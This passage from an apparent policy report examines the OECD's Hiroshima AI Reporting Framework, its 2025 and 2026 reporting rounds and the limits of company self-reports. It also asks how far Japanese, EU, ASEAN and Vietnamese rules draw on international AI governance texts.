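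The questions follow the code's eleven actions. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, they cover practices and policies in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the reports online so that readers can compare them.

Digital Policy Alert recorded that thirteen companies had agreed to take part in the framework by its launch. They included most of the best-known American developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. The first round had a deadline of 15 April 2025 and produced 25 reports. On 4 May 2026 the number of organisations with published reports was still 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group.

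According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the OECD found in the first answers that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to find and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing (red-teaming). But companies chose to take part and described their own practices, so the finding is weak evidence about developers who stayed away. It is also hard to attribute these methods to the code, because the large laboratories were already testing their models before the G7 wrote it.

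The answers were also difficult to compare. According to the Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research centre at a Mexican university, some organisations reported on particular models and others on company-wide practices. Some marked questions as "not applicable" because the subject fell outside their role.

In the same source, participants said that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what within their companies and made them pay more attention to risk. This effect is self-reported and quite modest, but it is the most direct evidence that a G7 text on AI has changed how companies work, since nobody would have had to fill in the questionnaire without the Hiroshima process.

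#### The May 2026 update

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, mainly to bring in smaller companies. The new questionnaire is simpler and has different questions for those who develop models, build applications on them or use the results, according to the OECD (2026). This should lead to fewer "not applicable" answers. The questionnaire also covers AI agents and lets companies cite testing tools they already use from an OECD catalogue.

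By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version, twice as many as in the whole first round. These are pledges rather than completed reports, and the deadline for inclusion in the OECD's next analysis was 1 September. The list extends well beyond frontier developers. It includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but also a preparatory school and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Organisations like the last two may have useful things to say about using AI responsibly, but they cannot report on whether a new model helps people make biological weapons.

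The published list does not include Anthropic, Meta, xAI or any of the large Chinese developers. Anthropic reported in the first round, and companies can join at any time, so its absence in May does not mean it refused. Meta was also missing from the first group in 2025, so there is more reason to suspect that it chose not to report.

#### What a report can prove

Companies that take part in the reporting system are listed under the Hiroshima process's "brand" on the OECD's website. The OECD stresses that this is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

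If a developer reports that outside experts test each of its models before release, readers learn only that the company has made this claim publicly. They don't learn how long the experts had, whether they could see the finished model, or what happened when they found a problem. A company that tests poorly could write a report that looks much like one from a company that does serious testing.

Reports of this kind can still be useful later if someone outside the company obtains its internal documents, for example through a leak. If the documents show that a model was released untested, journalists and customers can compare them with what the company reported, and regulators in some countries can punish misleading statements to consumers. Without access to test records, the framework mainly shows which companies are willing to describe their practices and which questions they leave unanswered.

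### Do laws and standards use the texts?

A national rule that cites an international agreement is better evidence of the agreement's influence than one that merely resembles it, because governments working on the same problem often arrive at similar rules. In their AI Guidelines for Business, issued in April 2024, two Japanese ministries told developers of advanced AI systems to follow the Hiroshima principles and code. Japan had led the work on both, so its government was carrying out a text it had largely shaped. The guidelines are voluntary, so they are evidence of compliance by the Japanese government but not yet by Japanese companies.

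The EU's use of the OECD definition of an AI system has more legal weight, because the definition helps decide which products fall under the AI Act. The G20 had endorsed principles drawn from the OECD recommendation that contains this definition, but there is little reason to think the EU would have chosen another definition without the G20.

The influence of the ASEAN guides is harder to trace. They have no counterpart to the Toronto scores, and companies do not have to report whether they follow the guides. Comparing national laws with the guides can easily mislead. Singapore's frameworks match the guides closely but predate them, so under the Toronto method Singapore could get full marks for following the guides without changing anything.

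Vietnam's AI law came after both ASEAN guides, so it is a better test of their influence. Its stricter duties for riskier systems fit the advice in the first guide, but the EU's AI Act, which is also binding, is the closer model. Crediting ASEAN would require a clause that cites the guide, or a record that Vietnamese officials changed a draft to match it.

Such a law also makes it harder to tell which company practices result from ASEAN's guide. A bank in Hanoi that starts documenting its loan system in 2026 may be following the guide, but it now also has a legal duty to do much the same thing.
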